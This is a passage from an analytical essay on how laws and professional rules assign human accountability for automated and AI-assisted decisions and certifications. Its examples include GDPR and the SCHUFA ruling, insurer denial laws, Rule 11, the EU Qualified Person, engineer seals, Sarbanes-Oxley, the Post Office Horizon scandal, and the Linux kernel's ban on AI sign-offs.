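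The court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank about the score's logic, which the bank probably didn't know, while SCHUFA, which did know it, would have no duty to explain it. So a bank clerk's signature may not make the result a human decision if the important choice came earlier in the pipeline.

Britain has since changed its version of the GDPR. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone). The Act doesn't define "meaningful" further, but ministers can specify in regulations what does or doesn't count.

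California has the most concrete definition of human involvement. Its privacy agency's rules on automated decision-making cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decisions. Human involvement requires a person to know how to interpret and use the output, to review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to change the decision based on that analysis. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, must comply by 1 January 2027.

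| | EU guidelines | SCHUFA ruling | UK Act | California rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the result | Required | Not enough if the lender draws strongly on the score | Not spelled out | Required |
| Competence | Required | Not addressed | Not spelled out | Must know how to interpret and use the output |
| What the person must consider | All the relevant data | Not addressed | Not spelled out | The output and any other relevant information |
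| Influence on the result | Must be real | The deciding question | Extent of profiling is a factor | Analysis must be able to change the decision |
| If the human falls short | Decision allowed only under one of three exceptions | Same, and applies to the score itself | Generally allowed with safeguards; tighter limits for sensitive data | Notice, access and, with exceptions, a right to opt out |

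The Uber ruling has no column because the Dutch court was applying the European test.

These tests could give different answers about the same person. Suppose a recruiter uses software that scores applicants from 0 to 100. She understands the score, reads every CV and can invite anyone she likes, but over a year she rejects everyone who scores below 50. She appears to meet California's definition, which concerns what she knows, does and has the power to do. In the EU, a rejected applicant could argue that reading the CVs never changed her decisions, and could cite SCHUFA if an outside company produced the score. The recruiter might reply that she agreed with the software because it was right. None of the tests sets a rate of disagreement that would settle this, so it would help her to keep notes on why she turned down a few borderline applicants.

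### Denials that only a clinician can make

Some American health insurance laws go further and allow only members of a particular profession to decide "medical necessity", meaning whether a patient needs the treatment a doctor has requested.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues involved, can determine medical necessity. The reviewer must review and consider the requesting provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

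Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually before the insurer issues it. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. That wording would cover a nurse's summary as well as an AI system.

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that older Americans can choose instead of traditional Medicare. Under federal rules, a physician or other suitable professional with relevant expertise must review a case before a plan refuses care as medically unnecessary. The reviewer doesn't have to share the treating doctor's specialty. The decision must consider the patient's history, the treating physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. In 2024 the federal Medicare agency told insurers that an algorithm can assist, but that a decision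 based on a larger data set instead of the individual patient would not comply.

Suppose a doctor asks for 20 days of inpatient rehabilitation for a woman who has broken her hip, and the insurer's software predicts 14 days from the records of similar patients. Under all three laws, "Similar patients went home after 14 days" would not be enough to justify a denial, but the reviewer's duties would differ. In California, the reviewing physician would have to consider why her doctor asked for 20 days and her circumstances, such as living alone on the third floor. In Arizona, the medical director would have to form a view that could differ from the software's. For a Medicare plan, it would also matter whether the reviewer knew enough about rehabilitation. None of these laws sets a minimum time for the review, which matters in the lawsuits patients have brought against insurers.

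All three laws require a clinician's review only for denials, so software can approve a request on its own. If an insurer receives 10,000 requests, the software recommends refusing 800, and each review takes ten minutes, clinicians need about 133 hours, compared with 1,667 to review every request. The rule also makes refusing care more work than granting it, whereas on the Home Office screen, accepting a recommendation took less effort than rejecting it. Some unnecessary treatment will be approved, usually at the insurer's expense, but a wrongful denial can prevent a patient from recovering.

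### Accountability for a whole function

A clinician who reviews denials is accountable for each one. Under UK financial regulation, by contrast, a senior person is accountable for an area of the business without approving its individual outputs.

Under the Senior Managers regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later expanded to most financial firms, every senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can take action against the manager only if it shows that they failed to take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach. A manager would therefore defend their conduct by explaining how the work was organised, such as who checked the suppliers and what happened when warning signs appeared.

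In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, and many customers couldn't use their accounts properly afterwards. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that the bank properly supervised the supplier running the platform, including getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready. The case didn't involve AI, but a manager who buys an AI system and relies on the vendor's word would be open to the same criticism.

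This kind of accountability suits errors that are visible only across many outputs. At Bhandari's client, a manager responsible for deviation classification as a whole would have had good reason to ask for the ratings by site. But it is a poor substitute for approval of each output when an individual needs an explanation. The woman with the broken hip wants to know why her insurer refused the extra six days, and an executive can show that the department is well run without explaining that refusal. An insurer can use both kinds of accountability, with a clinician answering for each denial and an executive for the arrangements under which clinicians make them.

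### When many hands make the decision

All of this assumes that somebody made the decision. In a large organisation, a vendor trains the model, a data team chooses its inputs, an analyst writes the prompt, a manager edits the result and a director clicks "approve". The director may have contributed the least, so it seems arbitrary to call the outcome the director's decision. Bovens's problem of many hands suggests that an outsider may be unable to tell whose decision it was.

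Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, separates forming a judgement from authorising it. Many people and systems can help to form the judgement, but permission to commit the organisation usually belongs to a few roles or comes from a policy that someone authorised earlier. A director who commits the organisation is accountable for doing so, even if others did nearly all the thinking. This was already true when all the contributors were human. Hill expects AI mainly to increase the number and speed of contributions and to make it easier to produce explanations that look complete.

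That answers the claim that there is no approver, but it doesn't show that the approver knew enough to decide. Hill's main concern is that competent people can pass work along in a way that leaves the approver without that knowledge. He calls this "qualification attrition", meaning that important assumptions, doubts and conditions weaken or disappear as material moves from one stage to the next. The person authorising the decision then can't find out everything they need to know. Hill offers a theory and doesn't measure how often this happens, but it is easy to see how it could.

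For example, a laboratory analyst writes that a drug stayed stable for 24 months in three batches stored below 25°C. An AI system summarises this as "stable for 24 months under recommended storage". A manager puts "24-month shelf life supported by data" in a briefing, and the director approves the label. Each version is a defensible summary of the one before, but the director doesn't know that the evidence comes from only three batches or that it depends on the temperature, and a shipment then spends the summer in a hot warehouse.

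We can't fairly expect the director to have known about the three batches from that briefing. But she could have asked what the 24 months depended on, or refused to approve the label until someone told her, and she has to explain why she did neither. If she did ask and the manager said there were no conditions, he or she has to explain that answer. SCHUFA adds a reason to look at what happened before the final approval, since the EU court was willing to treat a score as the decision even though it was calculated before the bank's staff had seen the application.

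## What does a certifier promise to a third party?

The director who approved the 24-month shelf life could have asked her staff what it depended on, but a pharmacist who buys the drug can't. He has never met the analyst or seen the data, and he stocks the drug because a certifier, someone with the right standing, has stated that it is fit to sell.

A certification has five parts: a statement, a person who makes it, an audience entitled to rely on it, an inquiry the person must make first, and a penalty if the statement is false. Much of what companies call certification lacks one or two of these. For example, a vendor's web page that describes a model as "independently verified" often doesn't name anyone who checked.

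### Why outside reliance raises the duty

A manager who doubts an approval inside the firm can open the file, question the approver or order another test. An outsider usually can't, and relies on the certificate instead of checking. A false certificate can therefore do more harm than no certificate. Without the engineer's seal, the building authority in the footbridge example might have asked for the calculations and noticed that the load was wrong.

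The loss from a false statement also falls on people other than the firm that certifies it. Suppose an extra check costs the firm £2,000 and makes a false statement one percentage point less likely, and a false statement costs each lender who relies on it £50,000. If one lender relies on the statement, the check prevents an expected loss of £500 and isn't worth making. If ten do, it prevents an expected loss of £5,000 and is worth making. But the lenders bear that loss, so a firm that considers only its own money will skip the check. A penalty gives the firm a reason to make it.

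The law also limits who a certifier owes a duty to, because a duty to everyone who might read a certificate would be hard to bear. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants had certified a rubber importer's balance sheet and supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that the company would show them to lenders. The company turned out to be insolvent, and a lender sued. New York's highest court refused to hold the accountants liable to a third party for carelessness, because a single mistake could then expose them to unlimited claims. But it allowed a new trial on the lender's fraud claim, because the accountants had stated as fact that the balance sheet agreed with the books. Someone who claims to know something without knowing it may commit fraud even if he believes it. Courts in many American states have since extended the duty, typically to people who the accountant knew would rely on the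 work.

### A lawyer's signature

Under Rule 11(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a paper to a US federal court certifies four things about it. The lawyer does so to the best of his or her knowledge and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances":

- the lawyer has no improper purpose, such as harassing someone or causing needless delay
- existing law supports the legal arguments, or there is a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law
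- the factual claims have evidentiary support, or the paper identifies them as likely to have it after further investigation
- the evidence warrants any denials of the other side's facts, or the paper identifies them as reasonably based on belief or a lack of information

"Presenting" includes signing, filing and "later advocating", so a lawyer who defends a colleague's brief at a hearing also takes on the certification. The lawyer doesn't promise to be right, so an argument can lose badly and still satisfy the rule, but a citation to an invented decision has no existing law to support it.

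A signer's honest belief in a court filing is not enough without a reasonable inquiry. In *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc.* (1991), a publisher of trade directories accused a rival of copying ten entries in which it claimed to have planted errors. A judge's law clerk spent an hour telephoning the businesses listed and found that nine of the ten entries contained no errors. The Supreme Court upheld sanctions against the publisher, which had signed the papers itself. The version of Rule 11 then in force made a signature "a certificate by the signer that the signer has read" the paper. The wording since 1993 doesn't mention reading, but a lawyer could hardly make a reasonable inquiry into a brief without reading it.

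A lawyer may start from a client's account or an associate's draft. The committee that drafts Rule 11 has listed reliance on a client or another lawyer among the circumstances that affect how much inquiry is reasonable. But it also calls the lawyer's responsibility to the court "nondelegable", and the Supreme Court held in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel* (1989) that a lawyer who signs a court filing represents that he has personally applied his judgement.

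Rule 11 has no separate standard for software. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, warns that even AI products built for lawyers can invent authorities, so buying one doesn't count as an inquiry. He also finds that judges apply the rule inconsistently. Some have declined to sanction lawyers who unwittingly cited fake cases, while many others see a clear violation regardless of intent. He wants an amendment to clarify what a reasonable inquiry into AI output involves. This is fairly easy to define for citations, since a lawyer can open and read each case. It is much harder to say how many of 40,000 emails a lawyer should read before relying on an AI summary of them.

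### The Qualified Person

Every batch of medicine released for sale in the EU needs a certificate from a Qualified Person (QP), an expert whose qualifications EU law prescribes. Using the template in the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the QP certifies that all manufacturing stages were "carried out in full compliance with the GMP requirements of the EU" and with the medicine's marketing authorisation. GMP stands for good manufacturing practice, and Purolea broke the American version of these rules. Pharmacists and other governments rely on the QP's work. A batch with the right documents is exempt from further controls when it enters another member state.

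Some QPs had also been asked to "certify" batches that neither came from the EU nor were going there. The European Medicines Agency's *Guidance on good manufacturing practice and good distribution practice* explains that EU law gives the QP no role in such cases and that the release documents must not refer to EU legislation. *General Regulatory Update* (Neary, 2026) dates this answer to December 2025. National inspectors don't oversee this activity, so a reference to EU law could easily lead a foreign buyer to assume a protection that doesn't exist.

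Before certifying, the QP must personally ensure only that the manufacturer's licence permits the certification, that the manufacturer has met any extra national requirements, and that the certification is entered in a register. Most of the substantive checks are in a list of 21 further points, including test results, the supply chain and investigations of anything unusual. The QP is responsible for these too and may delegate the work to trained staff or outside firms, but needs "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". Much of a QP's inquiry is therefore about whether other people's checks can be trusted.

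An outside firm may audit the factory that makes the active ingredient, but the Qualified Person (QP) must not release the medicine without knowing that the auditors gave a positive recommendation. The European Medicines Agency also expects QPs to make sure someone has checked for conflicts of interest, such as paying an auditor only if the factory passes. A QP at another site can take responsibility for one stage by signing a "confirmation", and the QP who certifies the finished batch can rely on it if a written agreement divides the responsibilities.

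A QP may certify a batch after an unexpected departure from the approved process if the product still meets its registered specifications and a risk assessment finds the impact negligible. The template has no line for recording such a departure, so a reader sees "full compliance" whether or not one occurred.

Software can supply evidence and record the decision, but it can't certify a batch. Under the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), a computer system that records batch release should allow only QPs to certify and should identify the person who did so. Stassen (2025), in *The European Qualified Person*, sees AI as useful for spotting anomalies and trends, but concludes that it can't currently replace the QP's scientific judgement or legal accountability. A QP who relies on a model to inspect tablets would need reasons to trust it, and the draft Annex 22 would provide some. According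 to Pharmaceutical Online, the draft requires an expert in the process to set the acceptance criteria before testing, and these can't be lower than the performance of the process that the model replaces.

The consequences for a QP who fails in these duties depend on the country. *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) leaves member states to enforce the duties through administrative measures or a professional code. It also lets them suspend a QP as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin. Neary expects the directive's replacement to apply from 2028.

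### The engineer's seal

In the United States, a state-licensed engineer who seals a design tells the authorities and the client that he or she was in "responsible charge" of it. The details vary by state. NCDOT's *Ethics Program 2026* (2026) summarises North Carolina's rule for engineers who work with the state's transport department. The engineer must have direct control of the work, with the authority to change or reject it throughout its development, and must be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions. If anyone disputes that the engineer met these requirements, the engineer has to prove it. An engineer who breaks the rule can lose his or her licence.

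Alabama's version of the rule comes closest to explaining why outsiders care about an engineer's control over the work. *Ala. Admin. Code r. 330-X-2-.01* requires enough control that the client "may reasonably presume" that the engineer is providing the service. A client who hires an engineer but gets a stranger's drawings under that engineer's seal has not received the engineer's service.

Engineers can still use other people's work. A Utah statute reproduced by CounselStack allows a licensee to seal a plan that another licensed professional partly prepared, if the licensee marks the portion he or she is responsible for and reviews it thoroughly. Until May 2024, North Carolina let an engineer take responsible charge only of an employee's work. *Law*, an article in NC Construction News, reports that the engineer can now also take charge of some work by people outside the firm.

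These rules are hard to apply to an AI pipeline. If it produces a complete bridge design in four minutes, there is hardly any "development" for an engineer to direct. The engineer could take charge by setting the loads, checking intermediate results and independently redoing the critical calculations, but this would use up some of the time the pipeline saved.

The licensing boards have not relaxed the standard. The North Carolina board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) make the licensee completely responsible "regardless of the degree of AI assistance". Licensees must also keep the system's inputs and outputs to demonstrate responsible charge. At the footbridge firm, the recorded inputs would have included the wrong load of 3 kilonewtons. ACEC, the engineering companies' own association, is less strict. Its *Artificial Intelligence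 Guidelines* (2024) suggest that firms "will likely want to" include human editing, such as an independent review by the person in responsible charge.

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, a case before the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), concerns an engineer who used AI-assisted tools to create design documents and reviewed them only "at a high level". The board welcomes new technology as long as engineers use it professionally. A high-level review looks too thin under North Carolina's rule, because an engineer who has only skimmed a design can probably explain its purpose but not why a beam is a particular size.

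### The chief executive's certificate

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after large accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify each annual and quarterly report, mainly for investors. Each officer states that they have reviewed the report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact, omits no material fact whose absence would make it misleading, and fairly presents the company's finances.

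The rest of the certificate covers internal controls, the procedures that keep a company's records accurate. The officers accept responsibility for these controls and certify that they have designed them so that important information reaches the officers. They also state that they have evaluated how well the controls work, and have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses and any fraud by people with an important role in the controls. Under the securities regulator's rules, officers can't have someone else sign for them under a power of attorney.

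A chief executive can't check every invoice and must rely on others, so many companies first ask divisional managers to sign internal "sub-certifications". These give the chief executive evidence and people to question, but investors never see them, and they don't replace the chief executive's own statement.

The controls cover software. If an AI system decides in which quarter a sale counts as revenue, the evaluation should cover who tests the system and who deals with its mistakes, but the chief executive doesn't need to understand the model. If the officers certify that they evaluated the controls and nobody looked at the ones for this system, that part of the certificate may be false even if the revenue figure is correct.

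The securities regulator can bring civil cases over false certificates, and section 906 of the Act separately adds criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison. The words "based on my knowledge" still give an officer considerable protection. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under the Act, denied knowing about a fraud of about $2.7 billion. Several of his former finance chiefs testified that he had known, but a jury acquitted him in 2005. The statement about controls partly limits this protection, because an officer who heard nothing may have to explain why the system for telling him didn't work.

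### Who can vouch for a machine's result?

All four certifiers may use a machine's output as evidence. A court sometimes needs a person to vouch for the output itself, and then it matters who that person is.

Donald Bullcoming stood trial in New Mexico for drunk driving. The main evidence was a laboratory certificate in which an analyst, Curtis Caylor, reported a blood-alcohol level of 0.21 grams per 100 millilitres, above the 0.16 threshold for an aggravated offence. By the time of the trial, the laboratory had put Caylor on unpaid leave for reasons it didn't disclose. Prosecutors instead called a colleague who knew the equipment and the laboratory's procedures but had neither run nor observed this test. New Mexico's Supreme Court accepted the colleague's testimony, reasoning that Caylor was a "mere scrivener" who had copied a number from a machine.

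In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the US Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. Besides the test result, Caylor had certified that the sample arrived with its seal unbroken, that its number matched the paperwork, that he had followed a set protocol and that nothing had affected the validity of the analysis. The colleague could not say whether any of that was true, or why Caylor was on leave. The majority compared the colleague to a police officer who knows how radar guns work but did not see the reading he testifies about, because another officer held the gun.

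The dissenters thought the colleague was an adequate witness for a routine test because the defence could question him about the laboratory's methods. Those questions would have exposed a bad method, but probably not a swapped sample. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Court extended the principle to experts who base an opinion on an absent analyst's statements.

These cases rest on a criminal defendant's constitutional right to confront witnesses, so they don't govern civil trials or commercial certificates. *Bullcoming* also didn't decide whether prosecutors could use a bare printout with no human statement attached, as Justice Sotomayor noted in a separate opinion, so a number that nobody vouches for may be easier to admit as evidence than one with a certificate. The cases' practical lesson is still useful for AI. An insurer's chief data scientist can explain how a claims model works, but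 only someone who saw the particular run, or has reliable records of it, can say whether the model used the right patient's file.

### Section 69 and the Post Office

Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, courts in England could once accept a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact only if two conditions were proved. The first was that there were no reasonable grounds for believing the document inaccurate because of improper use of the computer. The second was that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. Someone responsible for operating the computer could certify this to the best of their knowledge and belief.

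The courts did not demand much expertise. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted the evidence of a store detective who knew the shop's tills but was not a computer expert.

In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing the section. It argued that most computer errors are either obvious or caused by people entering the wrong data, and that proof that the machine was working wouldn't reveal data-entry errors. Compliance was also becoming harder as systems grew more complex, and someone who had received a document from another organisation's computer could hardly vouch for that computer. Parliament agreed, and the repeal took effect in April 2000.

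The courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. If the defence produces such evidence, the prosecution has to prove that the machine was reliable. This is sensible for a traffic light, because anyone can stand at the junction and watch it. But a defendant who wants to challenge an accounting system needs its error logs, which the other side usually has.

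The Post Office began introducing Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system, shortly before the repeal. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often prosecuted the branch's subpostmaster for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon, and the Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them. Seema Misra went to prison in 2010 while pregnant. Her expert had suggested possible faults in Horizon but could not get the data to establish them.

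In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, mainly because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems it knew about. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute.

Section 69 probably would not have prevented all this. Long after its repeal, Fujitsu employees were still using a standard paragraph in their witness statements that closely followed the section's wording and affirmed that the system had been operating properly. Mr Justice Fraser, who decided the 2019 case, called it a Fujitsu "party line". Named people were giving courts the statement that section 69 had required, but without an adequate inquiry behind it. The presumption made matters worse by leaving defendants to find the faults.

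Some lawyers and computer scientists proposed in 2020 that a party relying on computer evidence should first disclose known bugs, error logs and records of changes to the system. The other side's expert could then examine this material instead of relying on a general assurance. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on replacing the presumption. It suggested exempting everyday material such as text messages, digital photographs and breathalyser readings, because requiring proof for each could halt ordinary trials. The presumption was still in place when the consultation closed in April 2025.

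### Certifying the process and certifying the result

The Fujitsu paragraph was a claim about a process (that the computer was working), but the courts needed to know about a result (whether money was missing). Certificates vary considerably in whether they cover a process or a result.

| Certificate | Claim about the process | Claim about the result |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11(b) | The lawyer made a reasonable inquiry | The arguments and facts have support, though they may prove wrong |
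| Qualified Person | Manufacture complied with GMP and the marketing authorisation | No separate claim, although the batch must have met its specifications |
| Engineer's seal | The engineer was in responsible charge | Whatever the sealed document claims, such as that a beam can carry a load |
| Section 302 | The officers evaluated the internal controls | The report fairly presents the company's finances, as far as the officer knows |
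| Laboratory certificate in *Bullcoming* | The sample was intact and the analyst followed the protocol | The blood-alcohol level was 0.21 |
| Section 69 | The computer was operating properly | None |

Suppose a pipeline values 1,000 houses, each time correctly following a procedure that gives an acceptable figure 99 per cent of the time. A surveyor can truthfully certify all 1,000 times that the pipeline followed the procedure, but if she certifies that each valuation is acceptable, about 10 of her certificates will be false. Either kind of certificate can be useful, but a bank that takes the first kind to mean that the valuation is acceptable will lend against about 10 bad valuations, even though every certificate it received was true.

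To certify results, the surveyor needs evidence about the individual house, preferably from outside the pipeline, such as a visit or the price of the flat next door. The Supreme Court pointed to a similar solution in *Bullcoming*, where the colleague could have retested the blood the laboratory had kept and testified about his own result. In the convictions that the Court of Appeal quashed because of Horizon, the prosecution had relied on the system's data, with no independent evidence that any money was missing.

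## Should pipelines generate certifications?

If the surveyor certifies only that the pipeline followed its procedure, she is copying from its log, and the pipeline could issue those 1,000 certificates without her. It couldn't replace her if she certified that each valuation was acceptable, because it has no independent evidence about the houses. The answer therefore depends on what the certificate claims, and also on how much of it the pipeline produces. A pipeline might:

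- draft the wording of a certificate for a person to edit and sign
- pre-fill a statement about that person, such as "I have reviewed this valuation"
- apply the person's signature
- issue a machine attestation, which is a signed record, produced by software, that a stated automated check or step took place

(Software signs with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can then confirm that the record came from the holder of that key and hasn't changed since.)

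Drafting is the least troublesome of these, since certifiers have always used templates and juniors' drafts. It becomes risky when the draft supplies facts as well as wording. If the pipeline writes "I visited the property on 4 March and found no damp", the surveyor may leave the sentence in because certificates usually contain one like it. A safer draft leaves the date and the finding blank for her to fill in.

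A pre-filled "I have reviewed this valuation" is a problem because the pipeline prints it before the reviewer has opened the file. The statement becomes true only if she then does the review, and the finished form looks the same either way. An empty box where she writes what she compared the valuation with takes more work, but she would struggle to name a specific sale, such as "number 14, sold in May", without having looked.

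If the pipeline also applies her signature, she may never see the certificate. Linux's developers had to decide whether to allow something very similar.

### How the Linux kernel banned machine sign-offs

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system on most web servers and all Android phones. Contributors send proposed changes, or patches, to maintainers, who decide which ones to accept. Every patch needs a line that begins "Signed-off-by" and gives the contributor's name. By adding it, the contributor certifies the statements in a short text, the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO).

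People often take the line as a claim of authorship. Pinchart (2025), in *What about trust?*, corrects this by quoting the DCO, under which a contributor certifies one of three things:

- they created at least part of the contribution and have the right to submit it under the file's open-source licence
- it builds on earlier work that, to the best of their knowledge, has a suitable licence that lets them submit it
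- someone who certified one of these things gave it to them directly, and they haven't modified it

The contributor also agrees that the project may keep a public record of the contribution indefinitely, including their personal details. The DCO doesn't cover whether the code works or whether the contributor has read it.

Pinchart notes that developers still disagree about whether AI-written code fits the first or the second option. Either way, a program has no legal rights to certify and can't consent to the record, so a person has to make the statement.

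The argument over AI began in June 2025, when kernel developer Sasha Levin gave a conference talk about a patch he had generated with a large language model. The maintainer who had accepted the patch was surprised, according to Corbet (2025) in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development*. In July Levin proposed rules for coding assistants. An assistant would have to name itself in a "Co-developed-by" line and leave the sign-off to its human user. In *agents*, an email reply to the proposal, Cook (2025) called its licensing rules redundant but accepted the ban on sign-offs by assistants, which he said was unique to agents.

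Another developer asked how maintainers were supposed to know whether AI-written code infringed copyright. Levin answered that this was the purpose of the submitter's sign-off. Corbet was not entirely reassured, because submitters are hardly better placed than maintainers to judge the code's copyright status. Steve Rostedt suggested documenting that a sign-off also means the submitter understands the code and can fix problems in it.

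Senior maintainers discussed the question at their annual Maintainers Summit in Tokyo on 10 December 2025. *Leading items*, a report by the Linux news site LWN, records Levin's summary that they agreed a human must be accountable for every patch and that purely machine-generated patches are not welcome. Rostedt worried that a court might rule years later that a model had violated copyright, which would force a large clean-up. Ted Ts'o replied that developers could already submit code that belonged to their employers, and that this had almost never caused trouble.

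Levin then wrote the policy, and Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, merged it in February 2026. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* states that "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags" because only humans can legally certify the DCO. This legal claim is the project's own view, not a court's. As in the July proposal, the human submitter must add their own sign-off. They must also review all AI-generated code, ensure that it complies with the licence and take full responsibility.

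Because the duty to review is in the policy and not in the DCO, a contributor who signs off unread code breaks the policy but may not have certified anything false. The ban is hard to enforce because Git, the tool developers use to record changes, can add the sign-off line automatically, and the line looks the same whoever ran the command.

### The label that Linux dropped

The policy also asked contributors to name their AI tool and its version in an "Assisted-by" line. Torvalds had seen no need for a special tag at the Tokyo meeting, and Ts'o had pointed out that some people might lie. Levin replied that AI tools, at least, would follow the documentation.

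By July 2026 several maintainers had lost patience with the tag requirement. Layton (2026) proposed in *Documentation* that it be removed because not everyone followed it, it gave AI companies free advertising, and nobody was sure what the information was for. *coding-assistants* (Corbet, 2026) mentions at least one maintainer who stripped the tags before applying patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, objected in the *Documentation* thread that the tag was already useful for many patches in his areas.

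The next summit, in Prague on 8 October 2026, agreed to drop it. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) cites a count by LWN in which 1,884 of 18,533 changes for the coming release, about 10 per cent, carried the tag. One maintainer guessed that roughly 90 per cent of contributors now use language models. If AI had helped with half of all patches, it would have helped with 40 of every 90 untagged ones, or 44 per cent, and a maintainer could have inferred almost nothing from a missing tag.

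The ban on machine sign-offs remains, as do the Linux kernel documentation's broader *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, which ask contributors to be open about their tools and not to submit anything they can't defend. Maintainers can test whether contributors can defend a patch by asking them about the code, but they had no comparable way to find out whether a patch should have carried the tag.

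Other projects are stricter. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), Gentoo has banned AI-generated contributions since 2024, and NetBSD accepts them only with written approval from its core developers.

### Signatures that belong to one person

American drug companies face a similar restriction. Under the FDA's part 11 rules, each electronic signature must be unique to one person, only that person may use it, and it may not be reused by or reassigned to anyone else. Unless the signature relies on biometrics such as a fingerprint, the company must also ensure that any attempt by someone else to use it would take at least two people working together.

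A pipeline that stored a manager's password and signed for her would break these rules even if she had agreed to it. When someone signs many records in one session, the first signature needs every component, such as a user code and a password, and each later one needs at least one component that only the signer can use. A manager can therefore sign 200 records in an afternoon only by signing each one herself. This slows her down a little but doesn't make her read them.

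The US Patent and Trademark Office is just as strict about typed signatures. A lawyer signs by typing a name between two slashes, as in /Jane Smith/, and must type it personally. Under the office's manual, a secretary may not type it, even on the lawyer's instructions. In its 2024 guidance on AI tools, the office relied on the signature requirement to ensure that a person has reviewed documents drafted with AI. It also warned that trusting a tool to be accurate doesn't count as a reasonable inquiry.

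The law is not always this strict. In 2005 the US Justice Department advised that a president who has decided to sign a bill may direct an aide to affix the signature, for example with an autopen, a machine that copies handwriting. The president has still made a decision about that particular bill. If software signed every bill that met certain criteria, nobody would have made that decision. A reader who sees only the signature can't tell which of these happened, which is a good reason for the Patent Office to forbid both practices.

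### The robo-signing affair

The American mortgage industry offers a precedent for mass-producing sworn statements. In many states, a lender must prove the debt in court before it can take a borrower's home. Banks usually did so with an affidavit, a written statement in which an employee swears before a notary to have personal knowledge of the facts.

Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed as many as 10,000 documents a month. That is about one a minute over a month of eight-hour days. He admitted that he did not check most of what he was swearing to and that no notary was present when he signed. GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states in September 2010, and other large banks soon halted foreclosures too.

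DocX, a Georgia company, prepared mortgage documents for banks. Its employees signed one another's names, and notaries certified the signatures as genuine. The name "Linda Green" appeared on thousands of documents in several different handwritings. Federal prosecutors put the number of falsely signed documents at more than a million. DocX's former president, Lorraine Brown, pleaded guilty in 2012 and was sentenced to five years in prison in 2013. Its parent company paid $35 million to settle the criminal investigation.

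In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. The settlement covered other abuses as well as false affidavits. Most of the money was relief for borrowers, such as reduced loan balances. People who had lost their homes each later received about $1,480. The settlement also required the servicers to ensure that anyone who signed an affidavit had reviewed the records, and barred incentives that encouraged haste.

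Courts accepted affidavits in place of live witnesses because somebody had sworn to know the file. Banks called the defects in these affidavits technical, since most of the borrowers had fallen behind. But if 2 per cent of the amounts were wrong, 200 of every 10,000 affidavits would misstate the debt, and a judge would have had no way to tell which.

None of this needed AI. But a pipeline that applied signatures would no longer be limited by how fast Stephan could write, and it would make the practice harder to discover. Stephan's methods came to light because borrowers' lawyers could question him under oath about what he did when a document reached his desk. They couldn't question a pipeline, and the person whose name it applied might truthfully say they knew nothing about the document.

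### Certificates that no person signs

Web security depends on certificates that software issues with no human involvement, and this works well. When a browser connects to a secure website, it checks a certificate that links the site's name to a cryptographic key. Organisations known as certificate authorities issue these. Let's Encrypt, the largest, is a non-profit service that issues millions a day through the ACME protocol, a standard set of messages between the authority and a website's software:

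1. The website's software opens an account with the authority, using a pair of keys. It signs with the secret key, and the authority checks its signatures with the public one.
2. It requests a certificate for a name, such as example.org.
3. The authority sends a random code. The software must publish it, together with a fingerprint of the account key, at a set address on example.org or in the domain's public directory records.
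4. The authority looks for the code from several places on the internet, so that an attacker who has diverted traffic in one region can't easily fool it.
5. The software sends the public key it wants in the certificate and proves that it holds the matching secret key.
6. The authority signs the certificate and enters it in public logs that anyone can search.

The authority claims that whoever requested the certificate controlled example.org at the time of the check, and that the key belongs to them. It makes no claim about who they are or whether they are honest. A scammer who registers a domain name similar to a bank's can get an accurate certificate for it.

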